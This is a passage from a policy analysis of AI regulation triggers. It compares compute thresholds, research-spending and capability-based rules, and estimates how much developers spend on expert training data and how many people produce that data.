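A defender of compute thresholds can accept that expert data sets the best models apart. Good training tasks are worth more to a developer that can run a model through them many times, so a developer that buys the best tasks also has reason to buy a lot of chips. Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. If data and compute are complements, the models with the best data will usually be the ones with the most compute, and a threshold will still identify them.

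### Why good data calls for more compute

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) quantifies this idea for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain's figure of $2,400 in compute per task comes from this paper. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu calculated it for Mechanize, which sells training tasks and so has an interest in the result.

By August 2025, a model's attempt at a typical frontier training task ran to about 100,000 tokens. Lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so the three writers expected 500,000 tokens within a year. They assumed 64 attempts per task, as in the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They priced compute at $15 per million tokens, the amount customers paid for output from the Grok 4 model, because a developer that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell that output.

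500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task per run

Developers reuse tasks across experiments and final runs, and five uses bring the total compute cost of a task to $2,400. If each attempt uses 100,000 tokens, five uses cost $480, which is why the writers thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task.

Suppose a developer buys a task for $100 and spends $2,400 of compute on it. Paying $1,000 for a better task would raise the total by 36 percent, from $2,500 to $3,400. The better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36 percent more from it. Erdil and colleagues conclude that data spending and compute spending per task will rise in proportion.

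A simple model shows what that conclusion depends on. Let c be the compute cost of a task and p its price, and suppose that what the model learns from the task grows as p^a, with a between 0 and 1. A developer with a fixed budget then gets the most learning by paying

p = c × a / (1 − a)

The best price rises in proportion to compute for any value of a, but its level depends heavily on a. If quadrupling the price doubles the learning (a = 0.5), the developer should pay $2,400 per task. If a tenfold price increases the learning by only about a quarter (a = 0.1), it should pay about $270. Erdil and colleagues offer no measurement that would show which value is right.

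Mechanize predicted that within about a year developers would favor quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. The evidence so far is thin and mostly unfavorable. Before the year was up, Barber and Denain's interviewees put most tasks at $200 to $2,000. Later, in Mechanize's recorded discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, its engineer Stephen Yang explains that reinforcement learning needs so many tasks that developers end up wanting very large numbers of cheaper environments. Erdil adds that the compute spent on any single training task is "kind of small". He now applies the argument about matching quality to compute mainly to evals, the tests that developers run repeatedly on successive versions of a model. Both men were comparing training tasks with evals, so the "cheaper" environments may still be expensive. The hardest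 tasks may cost what Mechanize predicted, but the typical task probably does not.

Compute thresholds can still be defended if developers spend only a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, provided that the two grow together. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay written without knowledge of Mechanize's calculation, also suggests that spending on an environment could reasonably be within a factor of ten of spending on the compute to train with it. In the comments, the essay's author guesses that Mechanize overstated the likely price by ten times or more, partly because many tasks need only short attempts and partly because token prices include a large markup. The author expects total spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on compute for reinforcement learning. Developers can buy more chips from an established industry,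 but it is hard to increase the supply of good tasks quickly.

Data and compute also grow together in pre-training, though text grows more slowly than compute, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues write that the two grow roughly in line. Post-training builds on pre-training. Epoch AI's article with writers from Google DeepMind describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model. The gain was far out of proportion to the added compute, but the article stresses that such training depends on a strong pre-trained model, so a developer with the same tasks and a weak model could not have expected the same result.

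### A filter does not have to rank models

Heim and Koessler propose that crude measures should trigger duties that impose little burden and are easy to remove, and that regulators should reserve burdensome, lasting duties for measures closer to the actual risk. They point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. That rule is useful even if a platform with 44 million users does more harm than one with 50 million. A compute threshold can likewise be useful even if it misranks some pairs of models, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

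*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes sorting AI systems into tiers of oversight. Compute would set the lowest tier a system could be in ("a floor, not a ceiling"), and tests of dangerous capabilities could move it higher. The European Commission's power to designate models gives the European rules some of this flexibility, which Californian law lacks.

A filter also needs a margin for error, which depends on how far the threshold is below the frontier. Suppose the largest training run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To match it, a model just under the European threshold would have to make up a factor of 50 by other means, and one just under the Californian threshold a factor of 5. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. On those estimates, such improvements might be enough for a model under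 the Californian threshold to match the frontier, but not for one under the European threshold. The European threshold has this larger margin because it is low, although industry groups call the low figure outdated.

Heim and Koessler doubt that a small model could close a gap of several orders of magnitude in this way, because the developers of larger models can apply the same improvements. This argument is good for techniques that everyone learns, but weaker for expert data that only one developer owns, since its larger rivals may have nothing comparable. In 2024 they also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning added so little. Following that advice now would exclude reinforcement learning, and with it most of the compute that developers spend on expert tasks.

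Epoch AI and its co-writers expect the biggest spenders on compute to stay at the frontier, and they also defend thresholds as a filter. But they worry that compute could become a poor guide even for filtering if the compute that regulators count explains less and less of what models can do. They think periodically changing the threshold would probably not solve this, because developers are changing how they train models.

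### Chips are easier to watch than data

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares the inputs to AI on four properties that affect how easily a government could monitor or restrict each input.

| Property | Meaning | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Outsiders can notice large-scale use | High | Low |
| Excludability | A holder can keep others from using it | High | Medium |
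| Quantifiability | People can measure it in agreed units | High | Medium |
| Concentration of supply | A few companies control production | High | Low |

Compute is well suited to regulating frontier AI because it requires large amounts of physical hardware. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and a data center that houses one needs permits. Whoever holds the chips can cut off a user's access. TSMC makes most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML builds.

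Data is what economists call non-rival, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out. After one developer trains on a legal memo, the memo is just as useful to the next. This makes spending on data harder to interpret than the use of computing power, because each training run needs its own chip time, while a developer can buy a memo once and train every later model on it. Its data purchases in a given year therefore do not show what went into a given model.

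Defenders of thresholds can also point out that training data is easy to copy, which leaves compute as the more durable difference between developers. But the same data may also reach developers below the threshold.

These ratings describe data in general and don't exactly fit commissioned expert work. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling training environments, so supply is dispersed, but a handful of developers do most of the buying, and a regulator could monitor those developers instead. Measuring the work is harder. The 2024 comparison rates human talent as the least quantifiable input, and a lawyer's memo is similarly hard to measure because a regulator can count her hours much more easily than it can judge her skill.

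These arguments for compute concern measurement and control, and they do not show that compute tracks capability better than data does. In Heim and Koessler's preliminary ranking of possible measures, training compute and training data both get a "medium" rating for correlation with risk. Compute ranks higher because it is easier to measure and verify and harder to evade. Its advantage in detection is also partial, because a satellite image can reveal a data center but not which model is in training there. Regulators therefore still need reports from the developer or from the company that rents out the chips.

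### Where data and compute come apart

The complement argument works best for tasks that a model attempts many times, and doesn't apply to demonstrations, because they need so little compute. Developers behind the frontier seem to favor demonstrations. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to be more interested in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning, because large reinforcement-learning systems are hard to build and extra examples are easy to add to a fine-tuning mix. These developers are also the most likely to be near or below a threshold, where the compute count matters most, and their expert data would add very little to that count.

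A company that trains someone else's model on expert data, like the legal software company in the earlier example, combines a large training run with good data, but a threshold can miss the result unless the law adds the original training to the total. *Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to reach frontier capability below a threshold. Three start from existing models, by fine-tuning a smaller one, reusing parts of others, or expanding one. The fourth is to let a model compute for much longer when it answers.

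A developer with excellent data and few chips is an even harder case for this argument. In theory it should buy more compute, because that would make its data more valuable, but it may lack the money, or export controls may keep it from getting the best chips. Mechanize's reasoning then counts against the argument, because the more a developer's compute is worth to it, the more it should pay for training data. A developer that cannot get enough chips therefore has an especially strong reason to buy good tasks. It could end up with better data than its larger rivals and a model that stays below the threshold.

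### What would refute the defense

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a much stricter regime that would ban training above a threshold. The ban would work only if advanced models needed large, monitored clusters of chips and every model below the threshold remained safe. A threshold used only as a filter can tolerate more exceptions, but it still needs something like the second condition, which is that models below the threshold do not regularly match the best ones above it.

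Older frontier models don't test whether compute identifies the current frontier. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. Models below a fixed threshold will therefore keep catching up with past frontiers, while the largest runs benefit from the same improvements and move further ahead. This does little to reassure a regulator worried about one particular capability, such as help with biological weapons, because the capability is just as dangerous in a model trained with less compute.

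The case for compute thresholds would fail if several developers released models that fell below the threshold but matched the best current models across a wide range of work, including work their training data did not target. Models distilled from larger ones would be weaker evidence against it, since regulators could have examined the capability in the larger model first.

Nobody has yet established whether cheaper open models are closing the gap with expensive proprietary ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls the research on this gap sparse and ambivalent. It also summarizes earlier work by the same researchers, in which models trained on a constant budget eventually converge with the frontier on some common measures, including benchmarks whose scores level off near a maximum. On such a benchmark, two models can both score close to 100 percent while differing greatly on harder work.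 A convincing refutation of the claim that computing power identifies the frontier would therefore need tests on which the best models still have plenty of room to improve.

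## The case for rules based on the developer or on tested capability

Until someone runs such tests, nobody can be sure that compute will keep identifying the best models. Some writers on AI policy prefer rules that don't depend on any single input. A law could use a developer-based trigger, which depends on a company's size, revenue or spending rather than on the compute used for any one model. It could also apply to any model that shows certain abilities in tests.

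### Counting everything a developer spends

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one.

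Research spending includes chips, salaries and data. If a developer moves $300 million from its next training run to paying lawyers and doctors for training data, its compute count falls but its research spending stays the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan were thinking mainly of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Their argument also applies to expert data, and Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), explicitly counts data acquisition, staff and contracted services as research spending.

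A spending trigger also avoids some questions about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer that has to repeat a failed stretch of training should count it twice, and what "training compute" would mean for a model that keeps learning after its release. Repeated and continued training both cost money, so a spending total includes them without a special rule.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law largely regulates the institution. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after shipping it, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. They think AI is more like banking, partly because some risks don't come from any particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method. A collection of expert training tasks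 is similar to a secret training method, since its owner can use it to train every later model. A developer-based rule would also cover a company that put its best data into a model just below the compute threshold.

However, spending on data doesn't measure its quality. A company with a popular product gets records of its users' corrections almost for free, and training on a rival's outputs is cheap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that monetary costs are difficult to compare across developers. This may be especially true of expert work, since the same legal memo costs less where lawyers earn less.

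### Testing what models can do

The computer scientist Sara Hooker would base rules more on what models can do. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and argues that better data, such as data without duplicates or low-value examples, can make up for a smaller model. On one public leaderboard, the best scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

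These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they measure parameters rather than compute. A model with a twentieth of the parameters takes just as much compute to train if its developer uses twenty times as much text. Hooker's other objections don't depend on model size. Two models can have the same FLOP count even if only one has had safety training. Researchers can also predict a model's average error in guessing the next token much better than they can predict when a particular ability will appear, so nobody can say at what amount of compute models become dangerous.

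She also found a loophole in the American executive order, which set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training mix. Any rule that depends on the composition of training data would have the same weakness.

Hooker proposes ranking each year's models on an index and giving extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 percent. The index could combine compute with tests of specific risks and a measure of general performance. Regulators would compare specialized models with one another rather than with general-purpose ones. The cutoff would adjust automatically, like the European Union's poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median income. But a percentile cutoff depends on how many weak models people release. If 100 models come out in a year, the top 5 percent is five models, but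 if hobbyists release another 900, it becomes 50 even though the frontier has not moved.

*The California Report*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing an earlier bill, compares four kinds of threshold: properties of the developer, costs such as compute, test results, and impact such as the number of users. It recommends choosing the kind that fits the law's purpose. For safety rules, it describes test results and impact as promising but not ready for use, and it recommends using compute at most as an initial filter.

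It also calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". Small developers can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by head count. A company-wide measure could also cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger largely avoids this second problem because it counts only spending on advanced AI research, but it could still miss small developers with powerful models.

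### Three developers

The differences between these triggers are easiest to see with three hypothetical companies. One has a great many chips, another has far fewer but spends heavily on experts, and the third is a small team that fine-tunes an open model on data from a vendor.

| | Chip-rich developer | Expert-rich developer | Fine-tuning team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23, added to an open model's 3 × 10^25 |
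| Yearly research spending on compute | $3.5 billion | $300 million | $1 million |
| Yearly spending on expert data | $200 million | $700 million | $5 million |
| Yearly spending on research staff and other costs | $300 million | $200 million | $2 million |
| Total yearly research spending | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | $8 million |
| Yearly revenue | $6 billion | $150 million | $3 million |

Suppose that all three models are as good as any in the world at breaking into computer networks. Each trigger on its own would then give these results:

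| Trigger | Chip-rich developer | Expert-rich developer | Fine-tuning team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP, under the EU's counting rules | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Revenue above $500 million | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Tests of the dangerous ability | Caught if tested well | Caught if tested well | Caught if tested well |

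The European rules do not cover the fine-tuning team because the team added only 1 percent to the open model's compute, far less than the one-third that would make it a provider. The open model's original developer still has duties, but it may know nothing about the data that made the team's version dangerous.

Only the research-spending trigger covers the expert-rich developer without a test, and whether it does depends on the exact figure. If the company's budget were halved to $600 million a year, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would not cover it. Ball's draft statute still would, because its threshold is $1 billion over any 36 months, which the company would pass after 20 months. However, the draft gives a developer 120 days from when its audited accounts first show the spending, so the company could release a model before its duties began.

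### Moving costs and leaving them out

A developer might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in other fields, as when banking regulators check whether companies are under common control. So few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious. Ball's draft adds together the spending of affiliates and generally treats a 25 percent voting stake as control.

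Two independent companies working together under a contract are a harder case, because one could supply a pre-trained model and the other could fine-tune it on expert data without either spending $1 billion. A developer that bought the data from an outside vendor would not escape the threshold, however, because the payments would still count as its own research spending.

Companies can also argue about which costs are research, since the same chips may train models at night and serve customers during the day. Compute counts have a similar problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers can hide substantial parts of their work if they are allowed to leave out abandoned branches of development. It recommends counting data curation and the teacher models used in distillation, but not openly available resources, so the fine-tuning team would not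 have to count the open model's training.

Revenue is easier to check but can lag well behind capability. A new developer may spend heavily for years before it has many customers, as the expert-rich company does. Under SB 53, such a company would be exempt from the heavier duties even if its model passed the compute threshold.

### When tests come too late

A capability trigger measures the right thing, but only after the developer has built the model. *The California Report* points out that a developer can hardly adopt special practices for its training data if it learns only after release that the law applies to it. A research budget, like a compute estimate, is available before training starts.

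Tests can also understate what a model can do. Epoch AI and its co-authors show that OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without them. A model may also do better with a whole reference book in its prompt. A regulator that tested the fine-tuning team's model without the software available to users would underestimate the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a trigger based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. A company that never tests whether its model can hack, for example, would never find that it had to comply. They are therefore cautious about any such trigger, but say one might be reasonable for a model that clearly shows a highly dangerous ability.

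Most of this objection goes away if the law uses compute or research spending to determine who must test, and uses the test results only to determine what further duties apply. A large developer could not then avoid the law by not testing. Heim and Koessler likewise call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because capability thresholds supplement other kinds of threshold. This two-stage rule would still miss the fine-tuning team, whose compute and research spending are both too low to require testing.

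A spending threshold low enough to cover that team would also cover thousands of ordinary software companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a high threshold because it spares start-ups and lets the government's few technical experts focus on the largest developers. They accept that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, and argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

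### Combined triggers in Congress

American lawmakers have begun to use research spending as a trigger. A June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In July, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was developed from the same framework but sorts developers largely by spending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

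| Tier | Conditions | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly outside audit |
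| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed outside body for continuing risk assessments |

The two higher tiers combine affiliates' spending. Their revenue conditions could still exclude a developer that spends billions before it earns much, though the lowest tier's duties would still apply to it. Rep. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not on start-ups.

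The chip-rich developer would be in the top tier, with $12 billion of spending over three years. The expert-rich developer would meet the revenue and spending conditions for the middle tier if the bill counts data purchases, as Ball's draft does. But it would have no duties, because training its model took fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill applies only to developers that meet the compute condition, and spending then determines how much they must do. To cover the expert-rich developer, Congress would have to let either compute or spending suffice, an option that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention for combining model-based and developer-based triggers.

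A regulator could not easily correct this later. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending figures, but the summary mentions no power to lower them or to designate a model below the compute threshold, as the European Commission can. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it had passed 10^26 operations. States could not fill the gap, because the bill would prohibit them from imposing their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risk.

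LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to replace the fixed compute figure with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would write and regularly update. That definition could cover both the expert-rich developer and the fine-tuning team, but the center would first need a way to learn that their models existed and were worth testing.

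## How much is spent on human-made data, and how many people make it

The expert-rich developer in the last section's example spends $700 million a year on expert data and $300 million on compute. Some real companies have data budgets of that size, but they spend far more on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have each considered spending about $1 billion in a year on experts or training environments, and each spends at least nine times that much on compute.

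Nobody publishes a reliable total for the industry. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call data the least understood input to AI. Most figures come from leaked documents, unnamed insiders or founders who were raising money. They mainly cover commissioned work, such as demonstrations, training tasks and environments, not licenses for existing archives. They also leave out the people who wrote the public text that models are trained on, because developers seldom pay them. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) argue in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that paying those writers ought to be the largest cost of producing a model.

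### What the vendors take in

Mercor has the best-documented finances. The Information reported in July 2026, from the company's financial documents, that its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. That puts its 2025 revenue at about $360 million. According to 茄子's Chinese summary of the report, June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and Mercor forecast that this annual rate would reach $2.8 billion by December. If it meets that forecast, its total revenue for 2026 will be about $1.8 billion.

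Mercor's gross revenue includes the money it passes on to its contractors, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted when the annualized figure was about $450 million. Contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of what customers pay, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Gross revenue is the right figure to compare with compute spending because it is what developers pay, but only about $410 million of the $614 million went to the people doing the work. Mercor's gross margin was 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56 percent by 2030. At that margin, at most $440 of every $1,000 spent would go to experts, compared with about $670 now.

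Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has grown even faster. The Information reported in 2026 that Handshake's AI training business was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January and, a year earlier, no more than $10 million. Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*, and Kourabi and Patel put it closer to $1 billion a year in January 2026.

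Estimates of Scale AI's revenue vary the most. Zhu and Kang cite a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million for 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025, and several of Meta's rivals then switched to other suppliers. *Feeding the machine* reports that Scale later described its data revenue only as nine figures, or between $100 million and just under $1 billion.

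| Vendor | Date of figure | Yearly rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | June 2026 | $2 billion | All customers |
| Handshake | 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | AI training business only |
| Surge AI | 2024 to January 2026 | $1 billion to $1.2 billion | All customers |
| Scale AI | Late 2025 | $0.1 billion to $1 billion | Data business only |
| Micro1 | July 2025 | $0.1 billion | All customers |
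| Total | | About $4.2 billion to $5.3 billion | |

The table leaves out Turing, Labelbox, Invisible and many smaller firms. Turing was a staffing company until OpenAI approached it in 2022, and it gained business when developers left Scale. Kourabi and Patel describe more than 35 sellers of training environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. If 35 firms each had two customers paying $1 million a quarter, together they would take in $280 million a year. Turing and other mid-sized vendors probably take in more than that.

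A reasonable estimate for all vendors in mid-2026 is therefore $5 billion to $7 billion a year, of which Mercor receives roughly 30 to 40 percent. DePue's figure of $7 billion, for which he gives no source, is at the top of that range. *Feeding the machine* gives an estimate of more than $10 billion for 2025, which is harder to reconcile with vendors' revenue. The investors and insiders behind that estimate may have included licenses or developers' own data teams. A little of the vendors' revenue comes from other industries, and Kourabi and Patel think Surge also sells to Chinese developers.

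These market shares could change quickly, because developers use several suppliers at once and readily switch. The Australian company Appen, which got 80 percent of its revenue from five technology companies, lost 97 percent of its market value after August 2020. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, but Mercor's annualized revenue still rose from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months. A regulator that followed only one vendor could mistake a change of supplier for a change in total spending.

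### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend

Two reports of OpenAI's forecasts conflict. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* cites The Information as reporting that OpenAI expected the cost of acquiring training data to fall from $500 million a year to $200 million toward the end of the decade. PC Gamer suggests that OpenAI might be moving toward machine-made data. But the forecast looks old, because it comes with an estimate of $4 billion for OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The company later expected about $13 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*.

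In the other forecast, reported by the news site ForkLog, OpenAI planned to increase its spending on experts and training environments from about $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030. The figures come from *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*, an article by The Information about teaching models to use office software. The two forecasts may also cover different costs. If "acquiring training data" mostly meant licenses, that cost could fall while spending on experts rose.

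OpenAI expected to spend more than $9 billion on training compute in 2025, so $1 billion for experts and environments would have been about 11 percent of that. If that $1 billion grew to $8 billion in five years, or about 50 percent a year, the total for 2026 through 2030 would be roughly $21 billion. By 2026 OpenAI expected training compute to cost nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade, The Decoder reported. Spending on data may therefore shrink to about 5 percent of spending on training compute, though the comparison is rough because the forecasts were made at different times. DePue expects developers to invest much more equally in data and compute. If the whole vendor market grew at OpenAI's rate from $7 billion in 2026, it would reach about $37 billion in 2030, little more than a third of the $100 billion he forecasts.

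Anthropic's plans are less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the next year. In ForkLog's version, the money would pay for running simulated applications as well as building them, so some of it may have been for computing. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic uses more than a dozen environment companies. Twenty suppliers at $1 million a quarter each would cost only $80 million a year, so spending $1 billion would require far larger contracts or a lot of in-house work.

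Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year as $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments, spread evenly over the year, the $500 million spent in the first half would equal about 6 percent of that expense. It would be a higher percentage of spending on research compute alone, since the expense presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

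Barber and Denain, who spoke with nine people and got written answers from another nine, including both sellers and buyers, report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. If each task also took $2,400 in compute, as Mechanize estimates, the compute would cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion. The upper figure exceeds OpenAI's whole training budget for 2025, so the company is unlikely to have spent the entire $1 billion on cheap tasks.

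One interviewee had seen prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, about fifteen times the price of a simple website copy. A single software task can cost $20,000 in rare cases. Exclusive rights to data cost four to five times the usual price, so a developer who buys them gets much less data for the same money.

### Whether data cost more than compute

Zhu and Kang estimated that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They added up the revenue of vendors including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, then divided the total by the cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

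The two figures in that fraction differ in scope. The vendors' revenue includes purchases by all their customers, some of them for experiments and for models that were never released, while the compute figure covers only the last step in making certain models. For example, Google bought data from Surge, but Zhu and Kang list no Google models.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) helps correct the estimate. It compares the cost of final runs with all R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the two companies' final runs from the compute behind each released model. Multiplying 3.1 by the share of compute spending that went to final runs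 gives the ratio of data spending to all R&D compute spending, assuming the developers in Zhu and Kang's sample divided their spending the same way.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Corrected ratio of data to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.30 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.70 |

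On all three assumptions, data cost less than compute. OpenAI is probably the best guide to the other large American developers, which suggests that they spend about 30 percent as much on data as on research compute. MiniMax's ratio is high largely because of its video models, which accounted for much of its final training. Without them, its share for final runs would be about 12 percent or somewhat more, close to Z.ai's.

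Vendors' revenue supports the same conclusion. On the estimates above, Surge and Scale together took in between $1.9 billion and $2.6 billion from all their customers in 2024, while OpenAI alone spent $5 billion on research compute. By mid-2026, vendors' yearly revenue had grown to between $5 billion and $7 billion, but OpenAI's research compute spending was on track to reach $19 billion. Total vendor revenue was therefore at least 37 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 and at most 37 percent in 2026. Zhu and Kang expected data costs to keep growing rapidly while compute costs grew more slowly, but at OpenAI, compute costs seem to have grown faster.

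Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. Total spending on data cannot have grown that much. If vendors took in about $2 billion in 2024, 88-fold growth would mean they took in only about $23 million in 2023, when Scale already managed a huge labeling workforce and would soon be valued at nearly $14 billion. They say Mercor's growth from a very small base drives the figure, so they may have averaged companies' growth rates instead of comparing totals.

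Their two case studies assume that each training example costs $100. MiniMax trained its M1 model on about 140,000 examples, using roughly $500,000 of compute. At that price, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, they priced 600 examples at $60,000, compared with $360 for compute. They note that data would still cost more than compute at a tenth of the assumed price. However, the $100 applies only to examples made by people, and MiniMax may have taken many of its examples from free sources or generated them with other models.

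The compute figures also exclude the pre-training of the models that both projects built on. Even if MiniMax had paid the full $14 million, that would be only a tenth of what it spent on research compute that year. But a company that adapts someone else's model can avoid most of that compute cost, so data may be its largest expense.

### Who makes the data

Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". The more useful figure is its 30,000 contractors, who together earn more than $4 million a day according to The Star, or about $1.5 billion a year. Split among five million people, that would be less than $300 each a year, so most of the network must be people who have registered but do little or no paid work.

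The daily payments are consistent with Mercor's reported revenue. If contractors receive two-thirds of what customers pay, $1.5 billion in pay implies about $2.2 billion in revenue, which is close to the June rate. But Mercor's figures all come from the company itself, so their consistency doesn't show that they are correct.

The 30,000 contractors earn about $133 a day on average, which is about twenty minutes' pay at the highest advertised rate of $400 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports advertisements offering that rate to a civil rights attorney, $170 an hour to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Typical pay is lower. In 2025 about a fifth of Labelbox's contractors earned more than $90 an hour, and nearly a tenth earned more than $120. Surge's main platform paid around $30 an hour.

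Task prices also suggest that $400 an hour is unusual. People who write scoring guides told The Verge that it was common to spend ten hours or more refining one. If two-thirds of a $2,000 task price goes to the expert, ten hours of work pays about $133 an hour. A lawyer paid $400 an hour would earn the same amount in a little over three hours. The highest rates probably apply to very expensive tasks or to short jobs such as reviewing someone else's guide.

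These figures allow a rough estimate of the whole workforce. If vendors take in $5 billion to $7 billion a year and pass on two-thirds, workers receive $3.3 billion to $4.7 billion. That would pay for the equivalent of about 19,000 to 26,000 full-time workers at an average of $90 an hour, or 56,000 to 78,000 at $30 an hour. The number of people is much higher, because most work part-time and many contracts last only a few months.

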